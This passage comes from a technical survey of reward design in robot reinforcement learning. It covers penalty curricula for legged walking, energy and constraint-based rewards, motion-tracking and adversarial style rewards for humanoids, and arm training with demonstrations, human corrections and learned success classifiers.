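Walking also incurs penalties. We assume that every joint applies the average torque Hwangbo and colleagues measured, 8.23 newton-metres, and turns at 2 radians per second, while the body moves vertically at 0.1 metres per second. With Rudin's weights, the penalties are 0.016 for torque, 0.048 for joint speed and 0.04 for vertical speed, or about 0.10 in total. A standing robot still needs torque to hold itself up, for which we assume a penalty of 0.01. The table leaves out the other terms and adds a half-trained policy that moves at 0.2 metres per second with the same penalties as good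 walking.

| Behaviour | Speed reward | Total, published penalties | Total, penalties × 10 | Total, penalties × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Clumsy steps at 0.2 m/s | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.96 | 0.05 |
| Walking at 0.8 m/s | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.82 |

If the penalties are ten times too heavy, standing still is the best policy of the three. One wrong weight can have the same effect. Raising the joint-motion weight from 0.001 to 0.02 would reduce the total for good walking to −0.16.

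Good walking earns the most reward under the published weights, but a robot that has just started training can still get stuck standing still. Its first clumsy steps earn less than not moving, because the speed term barely changes that far below the commanded speed. Hwangbo and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which low penalties on torque and joint speed led to unnatural movement and high ones led to a robot that stood still. In *RMA* (2021), which trained a four-legged robot to adapt to changing conditions, a robot given the full penalties from the start "learns to stay in place".

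The remedy in both papers is a *penalty curriculum*, which starts with small penalties and increases them during training. Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied every term except those for following commands by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and changed after each round of training:

k ← k^0.997

By this rule k reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.61 after 300 and 0.94 after 1,000. When k is 0.3, clumsy steps already score higher than standing (last column of the table). By the time the penalties reach full strength, the robot walks well enough to score higher than standing despite them. *Tutorial 6*, an undated practitioner's guide, recommends a similar order for designing the reward itself, starting with terms for speed and balance, then adding stepping, then smoothness and safety.

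Heavy penalties can also make falling score better than staying up, because a fall ends the attempt. In Hwangbo's training, an attempt lasted up to six seconds, and a fall ended it with a penalty of 1. If the reward subtracted the squared speed error, a robot that stood still for the full six seconds when told to walk at 1 metre per second would lose 6, so it would do better to fall at once. Hwangbo and colleagues avoided this with a speed term that levels off at large errors, as Rudin's does. Other researchers add a reward for every moment the robot stays up.

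In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradual increase with a single switch. Their learner first trains on only the task terms. Once its policy reliably chooses actions that its own value estimates rate highly, the software adds the remaining terms and rescores the stored experience with the full reward. They tested this on 15 simulated control tasks with an added penalty on large actions. Without the switch, some learners never learned to run and scored points mainly by keeping their actions small. The switch made little difference when success already required small actions, as in balancing a pole, or when the learner couldn't master the task even without the penalty. It also helped a simulated mobile robot reach its goal while balancing speed, smoothness and closeness to a planned path.

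### Faults that appear on hardware

Hard footfalls don't damage a simulated robot, so a reward that produces good walking in simulation may need more terms before anyone tries the policy on a real robot. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained ANYmal to get up after a fall. Standing up was as easy to learn as their other tasks, but doing so safely was harder to specify. They had to revise the reward several times to deal with hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and blows to fragile parts. This took about a week, partly because the person training the policy had never worked with a real robot. Kim and colleagues consider a smoothness term crucial for preventing motor vibration on hardware.

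Fixing some failures on the real robot requires a better simulator, not a different reward. Hwangbo and colleagues trained their successful walking policy in a simulator that used a neural network to predict each motor's torque. They had fitted the network to less than four minutes of recordings from the robot. They also trained two other policies with the same procedure but simpler motor models. On the real robot, both shook their limbs violently and fell before completing a step. The researchers had spent more than a week tuning one of the simpler models by hand, without much success.

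### Shorter rounds of revision

Each walking policy in the 2019 work took about four hours to train. Two years later, Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics card. Training took less than four minutes on flat ground and less than 20 on rough ground, compared with 12 to 120 hours for earlier rough-ground policies. At 20 minutes a run, an engineer could try 24 rewards in an eight-hour day, compared with two at four hours a run. The researchers used this speed to make many training runs and reduce the set-up to its essential parts.

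By 2025, humanoids could learn about as quickly. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two models of humanoid to walk over rough ground while the simulator pushed them. They stress that engineers have to repeat the cycle of training, testing on hardware and correcting the simulation until the policy is reliable. Faster simulation shortens only the training, so someone still has to watch the robot and work out what went wrong.

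### Energy as the main term

Several of the penalties in Rudin's table discourage wasted effort, so a single penalty on energy might replace them. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tried this on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot:

r = −20·|v* − v_x| − v_y² − ω_z² − 0.04·(τ·q̇) + 20·v*

Here v* is the commanded forward speed. The product τ·q̇, torque times joint speed summed over the joints, estimates the mechanical power. The last term is a bonus for staying up that exactly cancels the speed penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot earns zero at any commanded speed. A robot walking at exactly 0.9 metres per second earns 18 minus an energy penalty of about 1.6, based on the energy use the researchers measured.

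Three policies, each trained for a different speed, learned different gaits. The table compares each policy's energy use in simulation with that of a conventional controller, which did not directly minimize energy use.

| Commanded speed | Gait learned | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
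| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

During training, the robot first learned to stand still and then to walk, even though the energy weight stayed constant. Torque, foot slip and sudden changes in command decreased, although the reward had no separate penalties for them. When the researchers removed the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at a high frequency, which could burn out real motors.

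The short formula relied on other parts of the training. The simulated ground was slightly bumpy, which encouraged the robot to lift its feet without being rewarded for it. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs produced unstable gaits. A single policy trained from scratch for all speeds learned only to walk and trot, so Fu and colleagues first trained it to copy the three separate policies. For very rough ground, they suggest also penalizing impacts to protect the hardware.

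Later work combined the energy term with other terms or limits. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) says that an energy term alone is usually insufficient, and adds terms for collisions, changes in command and the angle of the trunk. An energy weight that is too small has little effect, while one that is too large makes the robot follow speed commands less accurately. Rescaling the energy term for each speed allowed one weight to work in all the experiments. *LoComposition* (2026) combines an energy penalty with limits on the robot's operation. Higher energy weights made walking more efficient but left the robot less able to cross difficult ground. The robot learned to walk at every weight tested, so an engineer could choose the weight based on how much efficiency mattered.

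### Limits in place of penalties

Penalties are an awkward way to express limits. To stop a joint from turning past a certain angle, the engineer has to find a penalty weight that keeps it within range without restricting the robot's movement too much. Kim and colleagues instead state such limits directly, as constraints. They use eleven of them and keep only three reward terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth commands. For example, a joint may be outside its permitted range at most 2.5% of the time on average, and ANYmal's feet must rise at least 7 centimetres.

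For each constraint, the training algorithm adds a term to the objective:

log(d − C)/t

Here C is the measured quantity, d is its limit and t is a constant set to 100. The pressure to reduce C is 1/(t(d − C)). With a limit of 0.025, it is 0.5 when C is 0.005 and 10 when C is 0.024, so the constraint has little influence until the robot gets close to the limit. An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, so the algorithm starts with looser ones based on the policy's current performance, much as a penalty curriculum starts with smaller penalties.

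Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots this way, from an 11-kilogram quadruped to a 135-kilogram humanoid. They changed only one of the three reward weights between robots, but also adjusted several limits to suit each robot's size and shape. They then compared the method with a twelve-term reward. They tuned both for a robot called Raibo, then applied both to ANYmal, which is twice as heavy, adjusting only the torque weight for its mass. ANYmal followed commands about as well as Raibo with constraints, but with the twelve-term reward it followed them poorly and held its hips at odd angles. The term meant to keep its joints near a normal posture had become too weak, because the sizes of the rewards depend on the robot's build.

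Constraints are easier to choose than reward weights, although the three terms and eleven constraints make a list no shorter than the one they replace. An engineer can choose a 7-centimetre foot clearance by looking at the robot, but not a torque weight of 0.00002. To make a robot crawl under an obstacle, Kim and colleagues changed the permitted body height and hip angles without changing the reward.

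### Short rewards for humanoids

Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten terms for humanoid walking, where earlier rewards often had more than 20. Their terms reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a set height and staying up. Penalties discourage extreme joint positions, crossed or badly angled feet, a tilted torso and jerky commands, and they grow as the robot learns to stay up longer. Outside the reward, training also shapes the gait by ending an attempt when anything but a foot touches the ground, and by mirroring the robot's experience from left to right to encourage symmetrical steps.

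This reward worked on both robots and with three learning algorithms. A reward that works with one algorithm may not work as well with another. In *FastTD3* (2025), an earlier paper led by Seo, a reward tuned for the algorithm PPO produced a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with the FastTD3 algorithm. The researchers considered the second gait unfit for a real robot and added stronger penalties to smooth it.

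### A conventional controller's data

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a reward of only two terms, one for matching the commanded speed and one for moving in the commanded direction. The robot learned to vibrate its legs. A simulated two-legged walker, rewarded mainly for its speed, dragged itself along on its torso. Both earned about as much reward as policies that walked properly, so better optimization would not have helped.

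The researchers kept the rewards unchanged and added examples from *model predictive control*, a conventional method that repeatedly simulates the next fraction of a second and chooses the commands that minimize a cost function. They recorded this controller walking in the simulator, scored the recordings with the two-term reward, and mixed them into the learner's stored experience so that they made up 25% of it. The learner practised choosing its own actions in the states the controller had visited, from which good walking was achievable. It was not trained to copy the controller's commands. Nair and colleagues had mixed human demonstrations into a block-stacking robot's experience in much the same way, but they also used a cloning term.

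The four-legged robot now learned to trot in all five training runs. When the recordings showed a bounding gait instead, it learned to bound with the same reward. Shares of 50% or more did not produce regular gaits on the walker, apparently because too much of the training then involved states the policy could not reach by itself.

Xing and colleagues also trained a policy with a 21-term reward. In simulation, at a commanded speed of half a metre per second, its typical speed error was 0.091 metres per second. The policy that had learned from the controller had a typical error of 0.067 and used less torque. Both policies walked on the real robot, but the 21-term policy put its feet down harder. The researchers judged these trials by eye. Learning from the controller may be harder to use for varied commands, since mixing recordings at widely different speeds sometimes spoiled the gait.

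The controller has its own cost function, which weighs nine quantities, including body height, foot positions, torque and the force on the ground. A separate program sets the rhythm and height of the steps. The researchers set up the controller in less than half a day because they used existing software. They acknowledge that their method moves the work from designing the reward to designing the controller, and they recommend it mainly where a suitable controller already exists.

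### When a long list is worth keeping

A separate term for each fault makes a reward easier to adjust. An engineer who sees a robot bouncing can increase the weight of the penalty on vertical speed and check during training whether the penalty falls. With only an energy term, what to change is less obvious. Extra terms also add little to training time, since Rudin and colleagues spent most of their computing time simulating the physics.

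The main drawback of a reward with many terms is that it is hard to tune, because changing one weight can alter the effect of the others. Potential-based shaping made a humanoid's running less sensitive to changes in the weights, and recordings of human movement can replace many of the terms that describe style. Terms that protect the hardware are harder to remove. Kim and colleagues kept a penalty on jerky commands even though they also used eleven constraints, and Seo and colleagues kept one in a reward they had deliberately simplified.

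## Humanoids rewarded for copying human movement

A walking reward with a dozen terms describes a good gait indirectly, by penalizing faults, whereas a recording of a person walking shows the gait itself. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters for animation by rewarding them for matching such recordings, called *reference motions*, from moment to moment.

The recordings lasted from about half a second to five seconds, and most came from public motion-capture libraries. They gave the angle of every joint but not the forces behind the movement, so behaviour cloning had no actions to copy. The policy had to find suitable commands by trial and error.

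### The tracking reward

The reward for copying has four terms. Each is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the errors grow.

| What has to match | Formula | Weight | Value for a sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles, in radians | exp(−2·Σ‖error‖²) | 0.65 | 0.58 if one joint is 30° off |
| Joint speeds, in radians per second | exp(−0.1·Σ‖error‖²) | 0.1 | 0.90 if one joint is 1 radian per second off |
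| Positions of hands and feet, in metres | exp(−40·Σ‖error‖²) | 0.15 | 0.20 if one hand is 20 cm off |
| Centre of mass, in metres | exp(−10·‖error‖²) | 0.1 | 0.67 if it is 20 cm off |

The policy also receives the *phase*, a number that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the recording to 1 at the end and so identifies the moment to match.

The same reward terms and weights worked for 24 human movements, including walking, cartwheels and backflips, so the researchers could teach a new movement by changing the recording. However, each movement needed its own policy, and training often took several days. The characters could depart from the recording to keep their balance. A running character stayed upright after a forward push of 720 newtons lasting a fifth of a second, although training had included no pushes.

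A second reward covers the task:

r = 0.7·r_copy + 0.3·r_task

For a kick at a target, r_task rises as the foot approaches the target and stays at 1 after a hit. Peng and colleagues compared the full reward with each part alone, over 100 attempts:

| Task | Both rewards | Copying only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

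A character rewarded only for copying a baseball pitch got no reward for aiming. A character rewarded only for hitting targets with the ball hit the most, but by running towards them with the ball in its hand. An engineer who looked only at success rates would have picked this policy. Adding the copying reward discouraged running, because running doesn't match a recorded pitch.

### Starting in mid-air and stopping after a fall

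This reward alone was not enough to teach acrobatics. A character that jumps into a backflip but can't yet land it earns less than one that stays on its feet, so the reward discourages jumping. Peng and colleagues therefore started each training attempt at a random moment of the recording, with the character already in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. It could then practise landing before it had learned to jump, much as the brick-stacking arm could practise placing a brick before it had learned to pick one up.

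They also used *early termination*, which ended an attempt when a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground, so the character earned no reward for the remaining time. The table shows the trained policies' returns as a fraction of the maximum, with and without each measure. Most figures come from a single training run.

| Movement | Both measures | No starts from the recording | No early termination |
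|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, characters could fall over and imitate the movement while lying on the ground. A character on its back can still match many of the joint angles, which carry most of the weight in the reward.

When training episodes did not start from points in the recording, the character never learned the backflip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which earned a return of 0.730, compared with 0.791 for a real flip. These similar returns were misleading, and the researchers discovered the difference by watching the movements. A tracking reward therefore still needs a separate measure of fitness.

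### A learned reward for style

A tracking reward ties the policy to the timing of one recording. When Peng and colleagues had several recordings, they rewarded the character for matching whichever was closest to its current movement. This worked for five recordings of walking and turning, but with movements as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up copying only some of them.

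*AMP* (2021), also led by Peng, introduced *adversarial motion priors*, which replace the tracking formula with a second neural network, the *discriminator*. The discriminator receives two successive moments of movement. It learns to output 1 if they come from a recording and −1 if they come from the policy. Its output D determines the style reward:

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 for movement that the discriminator classes as recorded, 0.75 when its output is halfway between the two classes, and 0 for movement it classes as the policy's. Style and task each contribute half of the total reward. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so the policy has to produce increasingly lifelike movement to get the same reward. As in inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations determine the reward, but here they determine only the style half.

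This means the designer doesn't have to write a formula for how similar two poses are, or decide which recording the character should follow at each moment. The character can use any part of any recording, in whatever order suits the task. The researchers could therefore supply unlabelled clips and a simple task reward, such as one for moving at a given speed in a given direction.

Like other methods that train two networks against each other, this one is prone to *mode collapse*, in which the policy copies a small part of a varied collection of recordings and ignores the rest. The style reward also doesn't require the character to complete a movement. One character that was supposed to copy a front flip shuffled instead. When the discriminator received no information about speeds, another character held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling. The recordings also limit what the character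 can do. A character trained only on walking clips could not reach the faster speeds that the task required.

Both methods have since moved from animation to robotics. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes adversarial priors as a way to encourage a humanlike style and tracking as a way to reproduce particular whole-body skills.

### Fitting a recording to a robot's body

A robot's limbs differ from a person's in length, weight and range of motion, so engineers first have to adapt the recording to the robot, a step called *retargeting*. The simplest method is to copy the joint angles. Peng and colleagues did this for a simulated version of Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid that weighed almost four times as much as their human character. Atlas could reproduce the copied movements, but it needed new policies to do so. Policies trained on the copied angles reached 0.846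 of the maximum return for running and 0.630 for a backflip, while the human character's policies, transferred to Atlas without retraining, reached 0.013 and 0.014.

Copying a person's joint angles can put a robot's feet in the wrong place. A person with 90-centimetre legs who swings each leg 30 degrees forward and back takes 90-centimetre steps. With the same angles, a robot with 60-centimetre legs takes 60-centimetre steps. If the robot's body has to follow the person's path, its feet must slide 30 centimetres at every step. If its hips have to stay at the person's height, its feet never reach the ground.

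In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate people's three-dimensional movements from ordinary videos. They tested each movement on a simulated human character and kept only those it could perform, because some of the estimates were physically impossible. They then adjusted the proportions of a standard human body model to resemble the robot's, and looked for robot poses that brought 12 body parts as close as possible to their counterparts on the model.

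Errors can remain after this kind of processing. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) compared several retargeting methods and traced poor tracking to three faults in the converted recordings. In one dance, the robot sank as much as 60 centimetres into the floor. In a run, its legs passed through each other, and in another dance, its waist angle jumped. The simulator doesn't allow a foot below the floor, so a policy can't exactly match a recording that puts one there. Robots could still track most of the faulty recordings, but less reliably.

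*ReActor* (2026) retargets the movement inside a physics simulator, so the conversion accounts for contact with the ground and between body parts. On two humanoids, it left fewer errors than two leading methods, both of which produced faulty contact with the ground. The problem grows when researchers collect movements from large numbers of videos, because nobody can check them all by eye. *Movens-Zero* (2026) filters such a collection automatically. One test checks for moments when the body accelerates sideways or forwards while both feet are moving quickly, so neither foot could be providing the push. Another checks for body parts that pass through each other, such as a finger deep inside a thigh.

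### Tracking on a real humanoid

Gao and colleagues trained the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, to copy recordings of athletes' moves, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration, a jump with a half turn in the air. Even with a recording to copy, the reward still had 17 terms. Eight measured how well the robot matched the recording, and the other nine covered matters such as torque, jerky commands, slipping feet and joint limits.

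The robot's early jumps failed, so it learned to stay on the ground, where it incurred no landing penalties. The researchers kept the reward the same and changed the rule for ending an attempt. At first, an attempt ended only when the robot was 1.5 metres away from the recorded movement. They gradually tightened this limit to 0.3 metres, so the robot could learn to balance before it had to follow the jump closely.

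The resulting policies followed the movements poorly on the real robot. Gao and colleagues recorded these attempts and used them to train a second network, which corrected the simulator by altering the commands sent to the simulated robot. If the real motors were weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the network learned to weaken the leg commands. They then trained the policies further in the corrected simulator, with the same reward, and ran them on the robot without the correction. They report smaller tracking errors than with three other ways of handling the mismatch between the simulator and the robot.

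Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, reduced the reward for the same model of robot to seven terms:

r = position + orientation + speed + turning rate − λ₁·(joints near their limits) − λ₂·(jerky commands) − λ₃·(self-collisions)

The first four terms compare selected body parts with the recording. They have equal weights, and each is 1 for a perfect match. The software first moves the recording to the robot's position and turns it to face the same way, so a robot that has drifted off course can still earn full reward for its style. The penalties, weighted by λ₁ to λ₃, are the ones Liao and colleagues considered critical for a policy to work on the real robot. The reward has no separate term for steps, foot height or posture.

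Their recordings were often about three minutes long and contained many different movements. If attempts start at random moments, the robot spends most of its practice on parts it can already do. The researchers divided each recording into one-second sections and started more attempts in or shortly before the sections where the robot tended to fail. Without this change, the robot was still failing at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance in three long recordings after 30,000 rounds of training. With it, the robot learned each recording within 10,000 rounds.

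Liao and colleagues randomly chose 25 of the 40 long recordings in a public collection, and the simulated robot completed all 25 in a different simulator from the one used for training. They then chose 29 difficult clips that fitted into their test area and tried them on the real robot. It performed two cartwheels in a row, sprints, jumps with a full turn, the moonwalk and the Charleston, and it repeated the Ronaldo celebration five times in a row. They trained all the policies with the same settings.

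They don't give a success rate for the real robot, and they chose the clips themselves, so the results show what the robot can do but not how often it fails. They mention occasional failures when the robot lost track of its position, particularly while getting up from the floor.

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar division of the reward for the company's humanoid, Figure 02. Figure says it rewarded the robot for mimicking human walking, with heel strikes, a push from the toes and arms that swing in time with the legs. Other terms covered the commanded speed, power consumption and robustness to pushes and rough ground. According to the company, it simulated years of practice in a few hours, and ten robots then walked with the same neural network and no individual adjustments. Figure did not publish the weights of the terms or how often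 the robots fell.

### Soccer with and without human recordings

A soccer player needs to turn, kick and get up in an order that nobody can record in advance. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Google DeepMind trained a robot 51 centimetres tall and weighing 3.5 kilograms to play one against one without any recordings of people.

The researchers first trained two skills separately in simulation. One policy learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. The other learned to get up, using a reward for matching a few key poses from an existing hand-programmed movement. A third policy then learned the whole game against earlier copies of itself. At first, training pulled this policy towards whichever skill suited the situation. The pull faded once the policy's expected return was high enough, so it could improve on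 both skills.

Training without the separate skills failed in two ways. With a reward based only on goals scored and conceded, the robot rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. With the shaping rewards, which included a penalty for being on the ground, it got up and stood still, despite rewards for walking forward and approaching the ball.

Fast running and kicking broke the gears in the real robot's knees, so the researchers added a reward term that penalized peaks in knee torque above 5 newton-metres. The simulated robot also leaned forward to walk faster, which made the real one fall over, so they added a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. Policies trained with both terms rarely broke a gear.

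The real robot walked almost three times as fast as it did with the manufacturer's scripted controller and turned four times as fast. It got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. When it started on the ground and had ten seconds to get up and score, it succeeded in 58% of 50 attempts, compared with 70% in simulation. It turned quickly by spinning on the corner of one foot, which the researchers say would have been hard to script. A reward for copying people would probably have discouraged this movement.

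Skild AI, a robotics company, combined human recordings with self-play on the much larger Unitree G1. According to the company's account in Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), its S1 model first practised drills, such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds, each with its own reward and a human movement to copy. The model then played more than 140 years of simulated soccer against recent versions of itself, with scoring goals as the objective and no further demonstrations. Skild says the model learned to shield the ball, tackle and recover from falls, and that it can play against people and other robots in the real world.

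As of September 2026, Skild had not disclosed how much computing it used or exactly how it transferred the policy to the robot. Skild's robot and training also differ too much from DeepMind's for a comparison to show what the human recordings contributed. Both teams taught basic movements separately before self-play, but DeepMind used shaping rewards and a few programmed poses.

### Tasks that a recording doesn't cover

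Boston Dynamics' *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move* describes recording a football player performing a trick kick, the "Ghost Rabona", and training Atlas in simulation to mimic it. The recording shows how to move, but it also fixes where the ball is and when the foot meets it. Copying it is enough for a rehearsed kick. In a match, the ball is in a different place each time, and a policy that adjusts its kick loses some of the reward for matching the recording. The designer then has to decide how much accuracy is worth compared with style. One option is to start with the recorded kick and shift the reward towards accurate shooting as training goes on.

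Liao and colleagues set the goal after training. They trained tracking policies on many recorded walks, then trained a single model on the data these policies produced to predict both the robot's next movements and the commands for them. To steer the robot, they supplied a cost function, such as the squared difference between its predicted velocity and the velocity set on a joystick. The software adjusted each prediction to lower this cost, without retraining the model. The robot followed a sequence of four joystick commands without falling in 80% of 50 tests. But the model often failed to switch skills when the goal required a very different one.

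Some tasks have no suitable recording, so Peng and colleagues used poses drawn by animators to teach a simulated *Tyrannosaurus* and a dragon to walk. They also adapted recordings to new conditions. One character learned to land after jumping from a two-metre ledge, using a recording of a landing on flat ground. Atlas learned to climb irregular stairs from a recording of a walk on flat ground, but its gait was awkward, and the researchers suspect that the recording was partly the cause.

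## Robot arms trained from demonstrations, corrections and a success signal

Unlike the simulated humanoids, an arm that trains on a real table often has no exact positions from which to calculate a reward. Its reward is therefore often sparse, and people supplement it with demonstrations and corrections.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), Vecerik, Hester and colleagues taught a robot arm to push plugs into sockets. They first rewarded the arm for bringing the plug closer to the bottom of the socket, but it got stuck with the plug on the outside and never explored around the opening. A two-stage reward, first for lining the plug up with the opening and then for inserting it, worked better, but its weights needed delicate tuning. They replaced it with a sparse reward of 10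 for a finished insertion, combined with 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in 10 to 15 minutes by guiding an arm by hand.

Their method, DDPGfD, puts the demonstrations into the *replay buffer*, the store of past steps from which the DDPG algorithm learns. Each entry contains a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. The learner adjusts its Q-values so that

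Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The entry records what happened after action a. The learner uses the current policy π only at s′, to determine what the policy would do next. The algorithm can therefore learn from actions chosen by either a person or the policy, which makes it *off-policy*. The policy gradient in DAPG relies on the policy's own recent attempts, so demonstrations needed a separate term there.

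A typical demonstration had 25 steps, and only the last one earned a reward. The first updates raise the Q-value of that step, later updates raise the Q-value of the step before it, and so on back to the start. Vecerik and colleagues sped this up by also using returns over several steps, replaying demonstrations more often, and making 40 updates for every step of practice. They kept the demonstrations in the replay buffer throughout training.

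Because later rewards are discounted, the learner gets a higher return by finishing faster than the demonstrations. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an insertion that takes 25 steps has a return of 7.9 from the start, and one that takes 10 steps has a return of 9.1. The trained policies usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrations.

On four simulated insertion tasks, DDPGfD outperformed DDPG even when DDPG had the tuned two-stage reward, and behaviour cloning did poorly on all four. For the task of inserting a plastic clip, a single demonstration was enough. On a real arm, DDPGfD learned to insert a nylon clip faster than DDPG did with the tuned reward, though the researchers made only two runs.

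The program could score the real arm's attempts automatically because the clip was fixed to the gripper and the program had the socket's position. If a cable is lying loose on a table, the reward must be computed from camera images.

### Taking over from the robot during training

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained arms from camera images at the University of California, Berkeley. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

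1. An operator drives the arm with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions, and presses its button when the task is complete. In about five minutes this produces some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which train a success classifier.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The arm practises, with the classifier's verdict as its reward. The operator watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo.
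4. As the policy improves, the operator takes over less often and for shorter periods, and eventually stops.

The system keeps two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for practice. Corrections go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the practice buffer. Each update draws half its data from each buffer, so the human data has far more influence than its quantity would suggest. Twenty demonstrations of ten seconds contain 2,000 steps, while training to insert a memory card took 32,000. Ignoring corrections, each demonstrated step would be sampled 16 times as often as each practised one by the end of training.

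Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly steering the arm all the way to success, because the learner then overestimates the value of its situation and training can become unstable. The policy improved faster when the operator made a specific correction and then let it explore.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which a person also takes over the robot at times but the policy learns by copying the corrections. HG-DAgger had the same number of training attempts as HIL-SERL and about as many corrections. For flipping an object in a pan, the imitation policy instead learned from 200 demonstrations. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 trials.

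| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per task, imitation | Time per task, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
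| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Discounting again explains the speed. For the memory card task, γ was 0.97 and the policy acted ten times a second, so a success 8.3 seconds away counted for 8% of its full value and one 4.8 seconds away for 23%. The imitation method did not reward moving faster than the demonstrations.

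Luo and colleagues also tested three tasks with parts of the human help removed. Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard panel, and every time at flipping. Flipping is mostly one rehearsed motion, whereas the other two tasks require the arm to react to contact as it happens.

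These policies worked within narrow limits. The starting position usually varied by a few centimetres, and the researchers did not test the policies in unfamiliar surroundings. Researchers still compare newer methods with HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, does so on five real tasks, again starting from 20 demonstrations.

### When the success classifier is wrong

A classifier's mistakes become part of the reward. The classifiers in HIL-SERL were at least 95% accurate on test images, but this is only limited reassurance. If five in six test images showed failure, as in the training set, a classifier that always output "failure" would be 83% accurate. The test images also came from people, whereas training pushes a policy towards any images that earn a reward, including those the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

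Suppose the classifier labels a memory card as inserted when it is only lying on top of the slot. The arm can reach that position in 20 steps, while a real insertion takes 48. If the attempt ends at the first positive classification, the discounted reward is 0.97²⁰, or 0.54, for the false success and 0.23 for the real one. The policy would learn to lay the card on the slot, and its recorded success rate would be perfect. This is reward hacking, but the fault is in a trained network, so an engineer can't find it by reading a formula. If the classifier instead produces a false negative, the arm completes the task and gets no reward.

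The remedy is to collect more images of the situations the classifier gets wrong, label them correctly and retrain it. Luo and colleagues did this for some of their tasks. This follows the same loop as reward design, except that people add images instead of revising reward terms, and it still depends on someone noticing the error.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, faced a similar ambiguity when a robot put earbuds into their charging case. A properly seated earbud looks the same as one merely resting on the case until the gripper lets go. Their software waits for an event such as the gripper opening before it judges the result, and can require the result to persist over several images. If it is uncertain, it asks a person. For the earbuds, a person checked its verdicts anyway.

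### A large policy that practises

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. Later researchers applied reinforcement learning and human corrections to large pretrained policies. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several such methods, including ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with Q-learning.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed another, called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π∗0.6* to train a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks. The researchers then trained it on demonstrations of one task, let it practise, and retrained it on all the data collected so far.

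The reward is the same for every task:

- −1 for each step before the end
- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step if it failed

A person judges whether the attempt succeeded. The robot loses one point per step, so without discounting, the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took, and the robot does best by succeeding quickly. The penalty for failure, C, has to be large enough that failing early doesn't score better than succeeding slowly. For example, making an espresso in 200 seconds, at 50 commands a second, scores −10,000. If C were only 1,000, the robot would score better by dropping the coffee at once, just as a walking robot with heavy penalties can score better by falling.

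A second network learns the value function from camera images. For an attempt that is going well, the value is minus the number of steps left. The software uses it to estimate each action's advantage from the next 50 steps, or one second:

A = (rewards over 50 steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

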